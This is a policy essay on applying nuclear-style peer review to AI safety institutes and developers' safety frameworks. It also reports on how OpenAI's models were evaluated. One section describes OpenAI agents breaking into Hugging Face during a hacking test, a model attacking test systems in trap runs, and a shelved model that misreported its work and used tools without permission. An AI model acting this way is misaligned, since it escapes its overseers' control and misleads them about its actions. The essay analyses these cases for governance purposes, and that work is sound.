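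The team found the internal regulator's programme well established. It recommended that the IAEA check whether the regulator had enough people and money, and consider formal arrangements to protect its independence. The regulator needed to develop an inspection programme and have outsiders assess its leadership and safety culture at planned intervals. The team leader, Carl-Magnus Larsson, called the exercise a replicable model for other organisations. An AI company's internal safety team similarly checks the work of the organisation that pays its salaries. The advice the IAEA received on budget, independence and inspection would apply almost unchanged to the teams that six American companies have promised the White House.

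### What reviewers told Japan before Fukushima

Japan's mission is a hard test of the value of this kind of advice, because the Fukushima accident followed less than four years later. The mission reviewed the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which the government had created in 2001. NISA was part of the agency that planned the country's energy supply, within the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission double-checked NISA's work, according to the IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*.

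Ten regulators from nine countries, including France, Finland, China and the United States, spent six days on the mission. They praised Japan for updating its laws after incidents and NISA for its openness. They also noticed weaknesses that look serious in hindsight. NISA paid more attention to hardware than to how people and organisations behave, and Japan was slow to see the relevance of foreign accidents until something similar happened at home.

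The team was lenient on independence. It accepted that NISA was "effectively independent" of the agency that promoted nuclear energy, since the law required the minister to put safety first in any conflict, and it only suggested that legislation could make this clearer. NISA's career officials moved between NISA and other parts of METI, but the team treated this mainly as a loss of expertise. Its firm recommendation concerned the unclear division of work between NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission.

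After the Fukushima accident, an IAEA fact-finding team visited Japan, and one of the IAEA's lessons was that regulators' independence and clear roles must hold "in all circumstances". The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011) reported that Japan had received the same advice in 2007. That is true of the advice on roles, but the 2007 team had been largely satisfied with the regulator's independence.

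The team was also lenient about severe accidents. Japan had no legal rules for accidents worse than a plant's design allowed for, because officials considered preventive measures sufficient. Operators prepared for such accidents voluntarily, at METI's urging. The reviewers noted this and used their weaker grade of finding to suggest that NISA "continue to develop" its approach. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and left one working diesel generator for six reactors. Operators then struggled to pump water into the overheating reactors because nobody had provided a way to relieve the pressure inside them after a total loss of power, according to the IAEA Director General's report on the accident.

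The reviewers had no access to some of the most damaging evidence. A commission of the Japanese parliament later found that NISA had told operators they did not need to consider a total loss of power, then asked them to write the justification for leaving it out. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, the commission had to use its legal power to get the evidence after NISA did not respond to several requests. Invited peer reviewers have no such power and depend on what their host is willing to show them.

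Japan did little to keep attention on the 2007 advice. The official who led NISA during the mission left the post the following month, and NISA had six heads in its first eleven years. *Requirement for Qualification and Expertise of Nuclear Regulatory Body* (Morimoto and Sawada, 2021) points out that the government had still not asked for a follow-up by October 2011. Even a follow-up at the four-year limit the IAEA now recommends would have come in June 2011, three months after the accident.

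By the next mission, in January 2016, the Nuclear Regulation Authority had replaced NISA. This mission covered much more, including waste, research reactors and emergency preparedness, according to IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan* (2016). The team saw improvement but still wanted stronger inspections and better-qualified staff. In Phys.org's *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016), Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who assisted the team, said that the 2007 mission had already raised the inspection problem and that Japan had never acted on it.

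A tougher mission might not have prevented the accident. Morimoto and Sawada think the plant might have failed even if the law had required protection against long power cuts, although its operators would have been better prepared. They contrast Japan with Sweden, where a valve opened by mistake at the Barsebäck plant in 1992 and the escaping steam tore off insulation that partly blocked the intake of an emergency cooling pump. No country's safety reviews had considered this. The director of the Swedish regulator took it as a sign that his agency needed examining and asked the government for an international review. The reviewers found good work but many unwritten procedures, and the agency built a quality management system in response. The reviewers had no more power in Sweden than in Japan, but the head of the Swedish agency wanted to know what was wrong with it.

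### How the Network began and changed

AI safety institutes began to organise internationally at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, when governments signed a statement of intent on cooperation in AI safety science. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from an American think tank, notes that the statement set no specific goals or mechanisms. It only listed activities that cooperation "may include", such as coordinating research, sharing information and developing tests together. Germany and Italy signed but now take part only through the European Union, and Kenya joined instead. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

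China is not a member of the Network. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) thought that the United States and its allies might resist admitting the Chinese government, despite its importance to advanced AI and apparent willingness to cooperate. As a compromise, they proposed admitting individual Chinese researchers or university centres as associate members or observers. Nuclear regulators have gone further, as a Chinese and an American regulator served on the same team that reviewed Japan. Adan and colleagues also observed that the Network had no formal procedures for admitting members or making decisions, and saw it more as a gathering of separate bodies than as a single organisation.

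In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and gave the Network its present name. The name refers to measurement, evaluation and science instead of safety, which narrowed the Network's stated purpose to the science of testing. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

American policy had moved in the same direction. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had given the American institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the job of developing guidelines and helping industry to write voluntary standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI's participation should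 "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The network is unlikely to admit China soon when a founding member describes its own role in these terms.

The members did agree on some technical principles, which they published in February 2026. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), sets them out. Testers should decide what a test is for before running it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and state how uncertain the results are. They should also check performance in different languages, because a model's protections may work less well in some than in others. The members could not agree on how flexible report templates should be, and they left open whether every test should start from a theory of how the thing it measures could cause harm.

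The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, as UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports. *Best Practice* tells outside testers how to choose and run automated tests, in which software grades a model's answers. Its advice is practical and quite detailed. For example, it advises testers to avoid tests on which the best models all score too highly to be told apart, and to check a sample of the automatic grades against human judgements. But it covers only existing tests and does not explain how to interpret the results. It also excludes tests of AI agents, of a model's protections against misuse, of how a model tends to behave, and of whether a model helps people do harmful things better than an internet search would.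 The Network plans to take up agents next.

### What joint tests can teach

The Network's members have also tested models together. In July 2025 they published an exercise on AI agents, which are systems that plan, use tools and carry out tasks. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, and mainly aimed to improve the tests rather than rank the models. Britain, Singapore and Japan led the exercise, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea took part. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, does not list the United States among the participants. Australia drew on researchers from five organisations, including Mileva Security Labs and the AI institute at the University of New South Wales.

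Agents are harder to test than chatbots because the final answer may not show what the agent did to reach it. For example, an agent using a company's files to answer a customer's question might give the right answer after copying another customer's records into an email. An institute that grades only the answer would pass the agent, while one that reads the log of its actions would fail it, even if neither made a calculation error.

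Even simple tests can produce different results. The Network's guidance separates obtaining a model's answers from marking them. Marking should always be the same for results to be comparable, but obtaining answers is harder to standardise because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. To find the most a model can do, a tester has to adjust prompts and settings until it performs well, which specialists call capability elicitation. If one institute spends weeks on this and another uses the default settings, their scores may differ greatly, and the second may wrongly conclude that the model is harmless. The guidance therefore recommends that testers record every change they make and how it affected the results.

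Chance can also make scores differ. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI safety institute, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its true success rate on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere between 74% and 89%, so a second model that scored 87 might be no better. If the two models kept scoring 83% and 87%, a tester would need to ask each one roughly 600 questions before the gap passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Governments that get two different scores for one model should check the number of questions before they look for a deeper disagreement.

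Joint tests show how an institute works in practice, much like the part of an IRRS mission in which visitors watch an inspection. They do not show whether a minister can suppress an awkward result, a company can end the institute's access, or the institute has enough staff.

### Reviewing three AI institutes with the IRRS modules

A review of the whole institute would have to cover those questions, and the IRRS modules are a convenient starting point. The table applies them to Britain's AI Security Institute, CAISI and the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees developers of general-purpose models. The first row combines the government's responsibilities with the regulator's independence.

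| IRRS module | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government responsibilities and independence | Applies; its ministry also promotes AI | Applies; its department also promotes American business | Applies; the Commission also promotes AI |
| Management and staff | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Authorisation | Empty; it issues no licences | Empty; it issues no licences | Mostly empty; models need no licence before release |
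| Review and assessment | Applies to model tests, which need a company's consent | Applies to model tests, which rest on voluntary agreements | Applies; the law provides for model evaluations |
| Inspection | Empty; it has no right of entry | Empty; it has no right of entry | Applies in part |
| Enforcement | Empty | Empty, although its parent department controls exports | Applies; the Commission can fine developers |
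| Regulations and guides | Applies to guidance only | Applies to guidance and voluntary standards | Applies; it helps to write the code of practice for developers |

The British and American institutes lack the functions that give a nuclear regulator most of its power. A peer review mission to either institute would mostly examine its testing, management and independence. Reviewers could still record that no public authority has a duty to act on the institute's findings, much as the nuclear review team in Japan recorded the lack of rules on severe accidents. They would be unwise to recommend a licensing system, because neither government has asked for advice on that and both could refuse further visits. The EU AI Office is closer to a nuclear regulator, so more of the modules used in nuclear reviews would suit it.

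All three bodies belong to an organisation that also wants its AI industry to grow. NISA was in the same position, and its 2007 reviewers accepted a legal statement that safety came first. A team visiting an AI institute should ask for specific examples instead. It could ask when a minister last saw a result before publication, what changed afterwards, and whether anyone has delayed a report because of a product launch. It could also ask how many of the institute's managers came from the industrial policy side of the ministry and expect to return there.

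The empty modules need replacements that fit what AI institutes do, such as a module on the quality of tests. Reviewers could choose two or three finished tests, read the logs and compare them with the Network's principles. For example, they could ask whether staff wrote down the purpose first, looked for signs that the model had seen the questions in training, and had people check the automatic grading. They could then repeat one test on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, so they would not need a company's permission.

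Another replacement would cover security. An institute may have access to unreleased models, methods for getting round a model's protections, and questions about biological or chemical weapons. The Canadian institute recommends different levels of disclosure for the public, for trusted bodies such as other institutes, and for developers, who need the full details to fix a problem. A team could check whether the institute under review follows such a scheme, who can log in to the models, and whether its test computers are cut off from outside systems. The team could do this without reading the weapons questions.

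Reviews of AI institutes need a separate module on independence from developers, because a nuclear regulator can demand entry while most AI institutes depend on companies' voluntary cooperation. CSIS argues that the institutes lack the financial self-interest that affects companies' own safety work, but Adan and colleagues report criticism that the institutes are too close to the companies. The Canadian post asks testers to disclose their relationship with the developer. A review team could go further and examine the access agreements, including whether the company may comment on a draft, whether it has ever reduced access after a bad result, and which institute staff used to work for it.

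### Whether the institutes should review one another

The strongest reason for mutual review is that only a few institutes can test the most advanced models. Most other governments cannot repeat the British institute's tests of OpenAI's models with the safeguards turned off, so they have to decide how far to trust the results. A published review by foreign peers of how the institute plans, runs and checks its tests would give them a better basis for that decision than the institute's reputation. Companies might also benefit, since governments that trust one another's testers have less reason to demand their own versions of the same test.

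Reviewers would also take ideas home. The institutes have begun to specialise, with Singapore writing on how to test whole AI systems and France on what to prioritise when money and time are short. Countries without frontier developers could gain the most. Kenya's government is unlikely to examine an unreleased American model soon, but its officials will have to decide which AI products to use in public services. A mission to Kenya could help them learn to judge tests run by others, and a Kenyan on a team visiting London would see how a larger institute works.

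The main obstacle to similar reviews within the Network is its lack of detailed common standards. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Guidelines* (2018) run to 107 pages and are backed by detailed safety requirements. The Network has a list of principles and a short guide to one type of test. The guide does not cover most of the work that matters for severe risks, such as testing agents or a model's protections. Reviewers in those areas would have to rely on their own opinions, which a host could easily dismiss. For now, reviewers could limit their recommendations to areas where the Network has agreed on a principle and offer everything else as suggestions.

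Secrecy could also limit what a mission examines. Adan and colleagues expect that institutes will share tests with national security implications only with governments that already exchange intelligence, and that companies may withdraw from voluntary testing if they expect the results to circulate more widely. If a mission left out cyberattacks and biological weapons for this reason, it would examine the institute's least important work, and the public might take a good report as approval of all the institute's work. The host should therefore have to state on the report's first page which work the team did not see. A smaller group from countries with the right security agreements could examine the rest and publish a finding on whether it met the same principles.

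Unequal expertise is a smaller problem than some people fear, because reviewers do not need frontier expertise to assess independence, staffing and record-keeping. The IAEA's team for its own review included regulators from countries with large nuclear industries and from countries with none, and nothing suggests that this weakened its advice on independence. However, few peers could improve the British institute's hardest cyber tests, and that institute might end up supplying most of the reviewers for the others.

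It is harder to design a review system that withstands political change. Within two years of the Seoul statement, the Network had a new name and a narrower purpose, and the United States, its founding member, was taking part to "advocate for U.S. interests". A government that saw its institute mainly as a way to compete with other countries might treat an unfavourable review as an attack, or send reviewers who were lenient with allies. Nuclear regulators also work for governments with their own interests, but they can cite decades of agreed standards when a host complains.

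Reviewing institutes avoids some of the difficulties of reviewing AI companies. An institute has an office, a staff list and written procedures, which change more slowly than the models it tests. Reviewers can check whether an institute explains which harm a test concerns without agreeing that this harm is the most serious. Private ownership of the models is still an obstacle, because a company's contract may prevent the institute from showing reviewers how it tested that company's model. Institutes could add a clause to future access agreements that lets reviewers see the test records under the same confidentiality rules as the institute's own staff.

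A modest first mission looks worthwhile on these terms. Britain is the natural host because it coordinates the Network and has one of the most experienced institutes. It could volunteer, as the IAEA did in 2023. Its ministry would send the invitation and promise in advance to publish the report. The institute would spend two or three months assessing itself against the February principles and the July guidance. Another member, perhaps Canada or Singapore, would lead a team of six to eight people, none of them British, and the team would choose which past tests to examine. Two weeks should be enough to conduct interviews, read access agreements and repeat one test on an open-weight model.

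Britain should also set the date of the follow-up in the invitation. A year would be more sensible than four, because these bodies can change their name, purpose and leadership within two. The report should be addressed to both the minister and the head of the institute, so that the advice isn't lost if either is replaced. Until such missions have taken place in several countries and the common standard covers agents and dangerous abilities, other governments should treat a good report as evidence of careful work, not as a substitute for their own judgement about a model.

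## The Convention on Nuclear Safety and the published safety frameworks of AI developers

Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which came into force in October 1996, governments also review one another's nuclear safety by exchanging reports and questions, without sending a team abroad. AI companies now publish comparable documents about how they handle dangerous models, but no organisation runs a round of questions about those documents.

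### How the Convention works

The IAEA describes the Convention as an "incentive instrument", meaning that it relies on governments' shared interest in safety. It gives nobody the power to inspect a plant or punish a member. Members accept general duties, such as preparing for emergencies and keeping their regulator separate from bodies that promote nuclear energy. A member that cannot make an old plant acceptably safe must plan to close it, but may consider its energy needs when choosing the date.

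Members have declined to make the treaty much stricter. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have required new plants to be designed to prevent long-term contamination outside the site, and older plants to move towards the same goal. The United States and others objected. In 2015 members instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which sets out similar aims as non-binding principles.

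Review meetings must take place no more than three years apart. Members exceeded that limit during the pandemic, when they postponed the 2020 meeting and merged it with the next one in 2023. For the meeting in April 2026, national reports were due by 1 September 2025. The national regulator often does much of the work. The French regulator coordinated its country's report and submitted it on 28 August, according to ASNR's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). The head of the British regulator helped to present his country's report in Vienna, according to ONR (2026).

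Members then had until 15 December to send written questions about one another's reports, and the answers were due by 16 March. During the first week in Vienna, seven country groups discussed the reports. Each group mixed countries with large nuclear programmes, small ones and none at all. It heard each member's presentation, asked further questions and agreed on a short review of that country, which could list good practices, areas of good performance, challenges and suggestions. Members are expected to respond in their next report to earlier challenges and suggestions, and to those from peer review missions. A plant or regulator that ignores a mission's advice may therefore have to explain why to other governments later.

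### The 2026 review meeting

Eighty-seven of the Convention's 98 members (97 states and Euratom, the European atomic energy community) attended the meeting, according to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026). Thirteen members filed no report, and eleven filed late. Eight attended but gave no presentation. Members sent 5,481 written questions, or about 64 per report filed, and only 79 went unanswered.

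Some of these gaps matter less than they seem to. The thirteen members that filed no report have no nuclear power plants in operation, and of the 33 that asked no written questions, only Mexico has operating power reactors. Two other cases are more worrying. China, which is building more reactors than any other country, filed late, and Bangladesh, which is building its first nuclear plant, was one of three members that did not answer the written questions they received. The treaty's only sanction in such cases is to name the country in the summary report.

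Candour is harder to measure than attendance. The summary report describes the discussions as generally "lively and frank", but the members wrote that description. The members also noticed that the country groups had judged similar things differently, despite checklists meant to make the awards of good practices consistent. Each group adopts its reviews by consensus and includes the country under review, so a government can resist wording it dislikes.

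The treaty keeps the debates confidential. The organisers invited journalists only to the opening session and to the part of the final session in which members adopted the summary report. That report gives totals, including 164 challenges and 57 suggestions, but does not show which country received which. Governments can publish their own accounts. The Lithuanian regulator, VATESI, reports in *Lithuania’s success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* that all the participants agreed that Lithuania was properly meeting its obligations. This may well be true, but outsiders cannot compare it with what other members asked.

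Defenders of confidentiality usually argue that regulators would admit fewer problems in front of the press. This is reasonable as long as the national reports are public. Only twelve were on the IAEA's website when the meeting took place, but the IAEA posts the others 90 days after it unless a member objects to releasing its own. Outsiders can then read a country's claims, but they still cannot tell which ones its peers doubted.

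Consensus also hides serious disputes. One member told the meeting that it could only partly meet its obligations because it had lost control of a nuclear installation in an armed conflict. The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) directly blames Russia's presence at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant for preventing the Ukrainian authorities from regulating it effectively. Some members disagreed with how the plant was reported, and the summary report leaves their statements to a separate report by the meeting's president. A written review can keep hostile governments in the same process even though it cannot settle who is responsible for a plant.

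### What AI companies report

The nearest AI counterpart to a national report is a developer's safety framework. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company would set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how it would stay below them. If it could not, it would not develop or release the model. Where publication would increase the danger or reveal too much commercial information, the companies agreed to share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

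Twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks by late 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds capability thresholds in nine company policies and measures to protect model weights (the files that contain a trained model) in eleven. Nvidia and Cohere concentrate on risks in particular fields of use, while xAI and Magic rely more heavily on numerical test scores. Members of the Convention all report on the same treaty articles, so a reader can compare two countries' answers directly, whereas AI companies decide for themselves which topics their frameworks cover.

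The companies also report on their own progress. Before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) published an update on the promises it had made at Seoul and at the earlier summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and said it remained committed to them. OpenAI was judging itself, as Lithuania did in its account of its review, but Lithuania had first answered written questions from its peers and OpenAI had not.

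Reporting under the Hiroshima AI Process is more uniform. The G7 group of large democracies began the process in 2023 and agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that October. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, opened a reporting framework based on the code. Any organisation that develops advanced AI can fill in a common questionnaire. Its seven parts cover identifying risks, managing risks and security, transparency, governance, marking AI-generated content, safety research and wider human interests. The OECD publishes the answers online.

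By September 2025, when the OECD published an analysis of the answers, twenty organisations had taken part, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese companies, but not Meta or xAI. The OECD does not verify the answers, and the process has no round in which participants question one another. A company can report that outside experts tested its models without explaining who they were, how long they had or what they found, whereas other countries would probably ask for such details in a review under the Convention.

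### How outside groups score the frameworks

A few nonprofits do part of the job that countries do under the Convention when they question each other's reports. The French organisation SaferAI proposed its criteria in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which borrows from aviation and nuclear power and recommends that developers do most of their risk management before the final training run. SaferAI's July 2025 company ratings cover how developers identify, analyse, reduce and govern risks. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, publishes an *AI Safety Index*, in which a panel of experts grades companies in six areas, including safety frameworks, harm from current products and willingness to share information.

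| Company | SaferAI, July 2025 | *AI Safety Index*, July 2025 | *AI Safety Index*, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | C+ |
| Meta | 22% | D | D |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C− | C |
| xAI | 18% | D | D |

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both placed Anthropic first and OpenAI second in July 2025, and neither thought that any company was doing well. SaferAI rated Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while the Future of Life Institute put Google DeepMind clearly ahead. Much of this difference probably arises because SaferAI looked only at risk management, while the institute's index also graded companies' wider conduct. A company's overall grade is therefore not a reliable guide to the quality of its framework.

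*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria, with results from 8% to 35%. Almost no company set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, named a capability level at which it would pause development, or searched systematically for unknown risks. A company that adopted all the best practices already present in the frameworks would score 52%. If that is right, the companies could improve a good deal by copying one another. Country groups in Vienna record good practices so that countries can do the same.

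These scores are a limited substitute for peer review. The raters mostly judge documents, so a company can raise its score by writing a better framework without changing what its engineers do. No agreed standard exists, so a low score shows how far a company is from the rater's own ideal. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, which makes it easier for a company to dismiss its grades. The institute also sends companies a questionnaire, but they are not obliged to answer it, and some have not.

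### What outsiders learned about two Astra models

In 2026 OpenAI released a powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, and decided not to release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders could follow the first decision fairly closely through the company's published rules, but they learned of the second from a newspaper.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it must also reduce the risks during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends what to do. The company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

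On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability in Astra and was pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. It quotes the threshold, which a model meets if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given a general goal. Astra had scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did far better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and discovered two unknown flaws during the test.

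OpenAI also published evidence on Astra's behaviour. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later gave models very hard tasks from the same test, with a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs and Astra in none. These are OpenAI's own tests, but they are specific enough for another evaluator to question, for example by asking whether Astra had recognised the trap.

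Four weeks later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest about what it had and had not done for users. It was also more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI had presented the earlier Astra as its best model yet at staying within its authorised scope.

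OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained the decision to shelve the model in an interview with the Journal. But *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company publicly confirmed the decision only after the story appeared. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but outsiders cannot tell from this where the bar was.

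OpenAI's routine disclosures are not designed for such a case. The company publishes its main safety evidence about a model in a system card at launch, so a model that never launches does not need one. The capability thresholds in its framework concern what a model can do, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra failed on how it behaved. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of the Journal's report, argues that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. It acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard. These documents would exist even if the model was never released, and reviewers could ask to see them.

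### Questions a peer would have asked

A written round of questions would have been most useful on points where the public had only Jain's summary. The table lists questions that another evaluator or developer could have sent to OpenAI by the end of November, with a suggestion of who might safely read the answers.

| Question | Why it matters | Who could read the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which tests did GPT-6.1 Astra fail, and did OpenAI set the pass mark beforehand? | A company under pressure can move a mark it has not written down | The public, except for the test questions |
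| Did staff use the model before or after the decision? | A model can cause harm inside the company without being released | The public |
| What did the Safety Advisory Group recommend? | Leadership may reject its advice | The public, in outline |
| Why did honesty get worse during training? | Other developers may be using similar methods | AI safety institutes; rivals in general terms |
| What changed before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November? | The answer would show whether OpenAI fixed the problem or only reduced it | The public in part; institutes in full |

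The question about staff use may be the most important. OpenAI states in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that it introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before anyone uses it internally. If GPT-6.1 Astra passed that test and then failed a later one, the first test may be too weak. If it failed the first test, peers would want to know how OpenAI got as far as planning a launch.

Some answers would have to stay private. Test questions lose their value if they end up in a model's training data, and details of an unpatched flaw could help attackers. Training methods and release dates are commercially valuable. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public that summer. An early warning about a failed model could therefore have affected investors' decisions as well as public opinion.

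Competitors exchange sensitive safety information when they have a clear reason to. The two flaws that Astra found were in V8, the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI committed to reporting them to the maintainers of V8, which Google leads. Software companies routinely report flaws privately, allow time for a fix and publish the details later. AI developers could do the same when they learn why a training method made a model less honest, although they would have to agree on how long a rival may keep the explanation private.

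### Who the peers could be

Rival developers would ask the best technical questions. One developer's conduct can also affect another's safety rules. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reports that critics singled out this clause. OpenAI has said that it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. A rival accused of weak safeguards should have a chance to respond before OpenAI cites them as a reason to lower its own.

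Rivals are also the peers most likely to misuse the process. In August, Axios described OpenAI and Anthropic as publicly diverging over safety. OpenAI had paused some work days after Anthropic insisted that its own measures were strong enough for it to continue. A company in that position could use its questions to promote itself. Companies might also go easy on each other, hoping for the same treatment. They should therefore submit questions through a neutral body that can merge duplicates and remove requests for commercial secrets, which would also reduce the antitrust risk.

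AI safety institutes are better suited to run the process because they do not sell models. A group of institutes could receive the confidential answers, since the Seoul commitments already allow companies to share details with trusted bodies. No treaty would oblige anyone to reply, but the institutes could publish how many questions each company left unanswered. This would take little effort, and the Convention's summary report similarly names the countries that did not respond.

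States are the peers under the Convention. In a review of AI developers, they could ask questions that companies and institutes are unlikely to raise, such as whether a developer would warn a foreign government about a dangerous model. But many states lack the expertise to question test results. The Convention has 33 silent members, which suggests that a review can work without everyone taking part, as long as the countries with the most knowledge do. Still, a state with no developers of its own has citizens who use the models, so it should be able to send questions through an institute.

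A three-year review cycle would be far too slow. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI published the current version of its framework in April 2025 and was rewriting it sixteen months later. Two rounds a year, with extra questions after a serious event, would be more useful. However, written review needs no site visit, so it works regardless of where a company trains a model or how many copies exist.

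Companies may object that the process punishes honesty, because OpenAI would face awkward questions for shelving a model while a developer that released a similar one without examining it closely would have nothing to explain. The remedy is to ask every developer the same questions on a fixed date, including which models it decided not to release in the past six months and why. OpenAI has offered to start work on voluntary standards with other leading developers, with or without government support. A shared questionnaire, with written replies and a right to ask follow-up questions, could be an early part of that work.

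## How IAEA standards are revised and how fast AI standards go out of date

OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework sixteen months after publishing it. The IAEA takes longer than that to revise a single safety guide, even when the process goes smoothly. This matters for peer review because reviewers need a standard that still fits the work they are reviewing.

### The three tiers of standards

The IAEA's safety standards have three tiers. The top tier is one short document, the Safety Fundamentals, which sets out the purpose and principles of nuclear safety, such as the operator's prime responsibility for it. The second tier, the Safety Requirements, states what governments, regulators and operators have to do. The IAEA counts seven general volumes in this tier and seven on particular kinds of facility or activity. The bottom tier, the Safety Guides, recommends ways to meet the requirements,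 but an operator may choose a different way.

This structure took a long time to settle. From 1974 to 1996, four separate programmes wrote standards and produced three different sets of Fundamentals, according to IAEA slides on the system's history (2011). In 1996 the agency gave the work to a Commission on Safety Standards and four specialist committees, and in 2006, 49 years after its founding, it merged the three sets into one. A list of AI governance principles meant to be permanent would probably need to be rewritten at least once.

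### From proposal to publication

IAEA staff first write a proposal explaining why a standard needs changing. Specialist committees, whose members come from national authorities, review the proposal, and the Commission decides whether to approve it. Staff and outside experts then write a draft. After an internal check and a first committee review, the draft goes to all member states for 120 days. Each government is expected to consult its own organisations and send a single set of comments. Staff list every comment and their response in a table, and the committees check that the new draft deals with the comments properly. The IAEA does not expect new points at that stage.

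The Commission then decides whether to endorse the text. Fundamentals and Requirements go on to the Board of Governors, while guides need only the Director General's authority. The IAEA's *Step by Step Preparation and Review Process* (2020) gives a minimum time for each of the 14 steps, which the table groups into stages.

| Stage | Who decides | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Specialist committees, then the Commission | 7 months |
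| Drafting | IAEA staff with outside experts | 2 to 12 months |
| First review | IAEA staff, then the committees | 4 months |
| Member states' comments and the IAEA's response | Governments comment; staff revise | 6 to 8 months |
| Second review | IAEA staff, then the committees | 4 months |
| Editing and endorsement | The Commission | 4 months |
| Approval of Fundamentals and Requirements | The Board of Governors | 3.5 months |
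| Publication | IAEA staff | 1 month |

A guide therefore takes at least 28 to 40 months, and a volume of requirements 31.5 to 43.5 months. The lower figures apply only to an addendum, a short addition to an existing standard. They also assume that no committee sends the text back.

In practice, revisions take longer. The IAEA began reviewing its requirements in 2011, after the Fukushima accident, and found that they needed only a small set of amendments. Even so, the Board did not approve the changes to five volumes until March 2015, and the new editions came out in 2016. In the IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2022), dated 31 March, staff proposed a full revision of the 2010 guide on licensing nuclear installations. A later, undated IAEA status list shows the revised guide still waiting for the Commission's endorsement. The revision of the 2015 emergency preparedness requirements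 had reached only the third of the 14 steps in August 2025, according to *IAEA Safety Standards Series (NUSSC)* (2025), a list kept by the German nuclear safety organisation GRS. At the minimum speed, the new edition could not appear before late 2027.

Most of this time goes to consultation, so that every member state has a chance to object. A regulator in a small country can therefore adopt an IAEA requirement without much fear that it reflects one country's reactor industry. OSART reviewers also rely on this consultation when a plant manager disputes a requirement they have cited.

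### Why the top tier can stay the same

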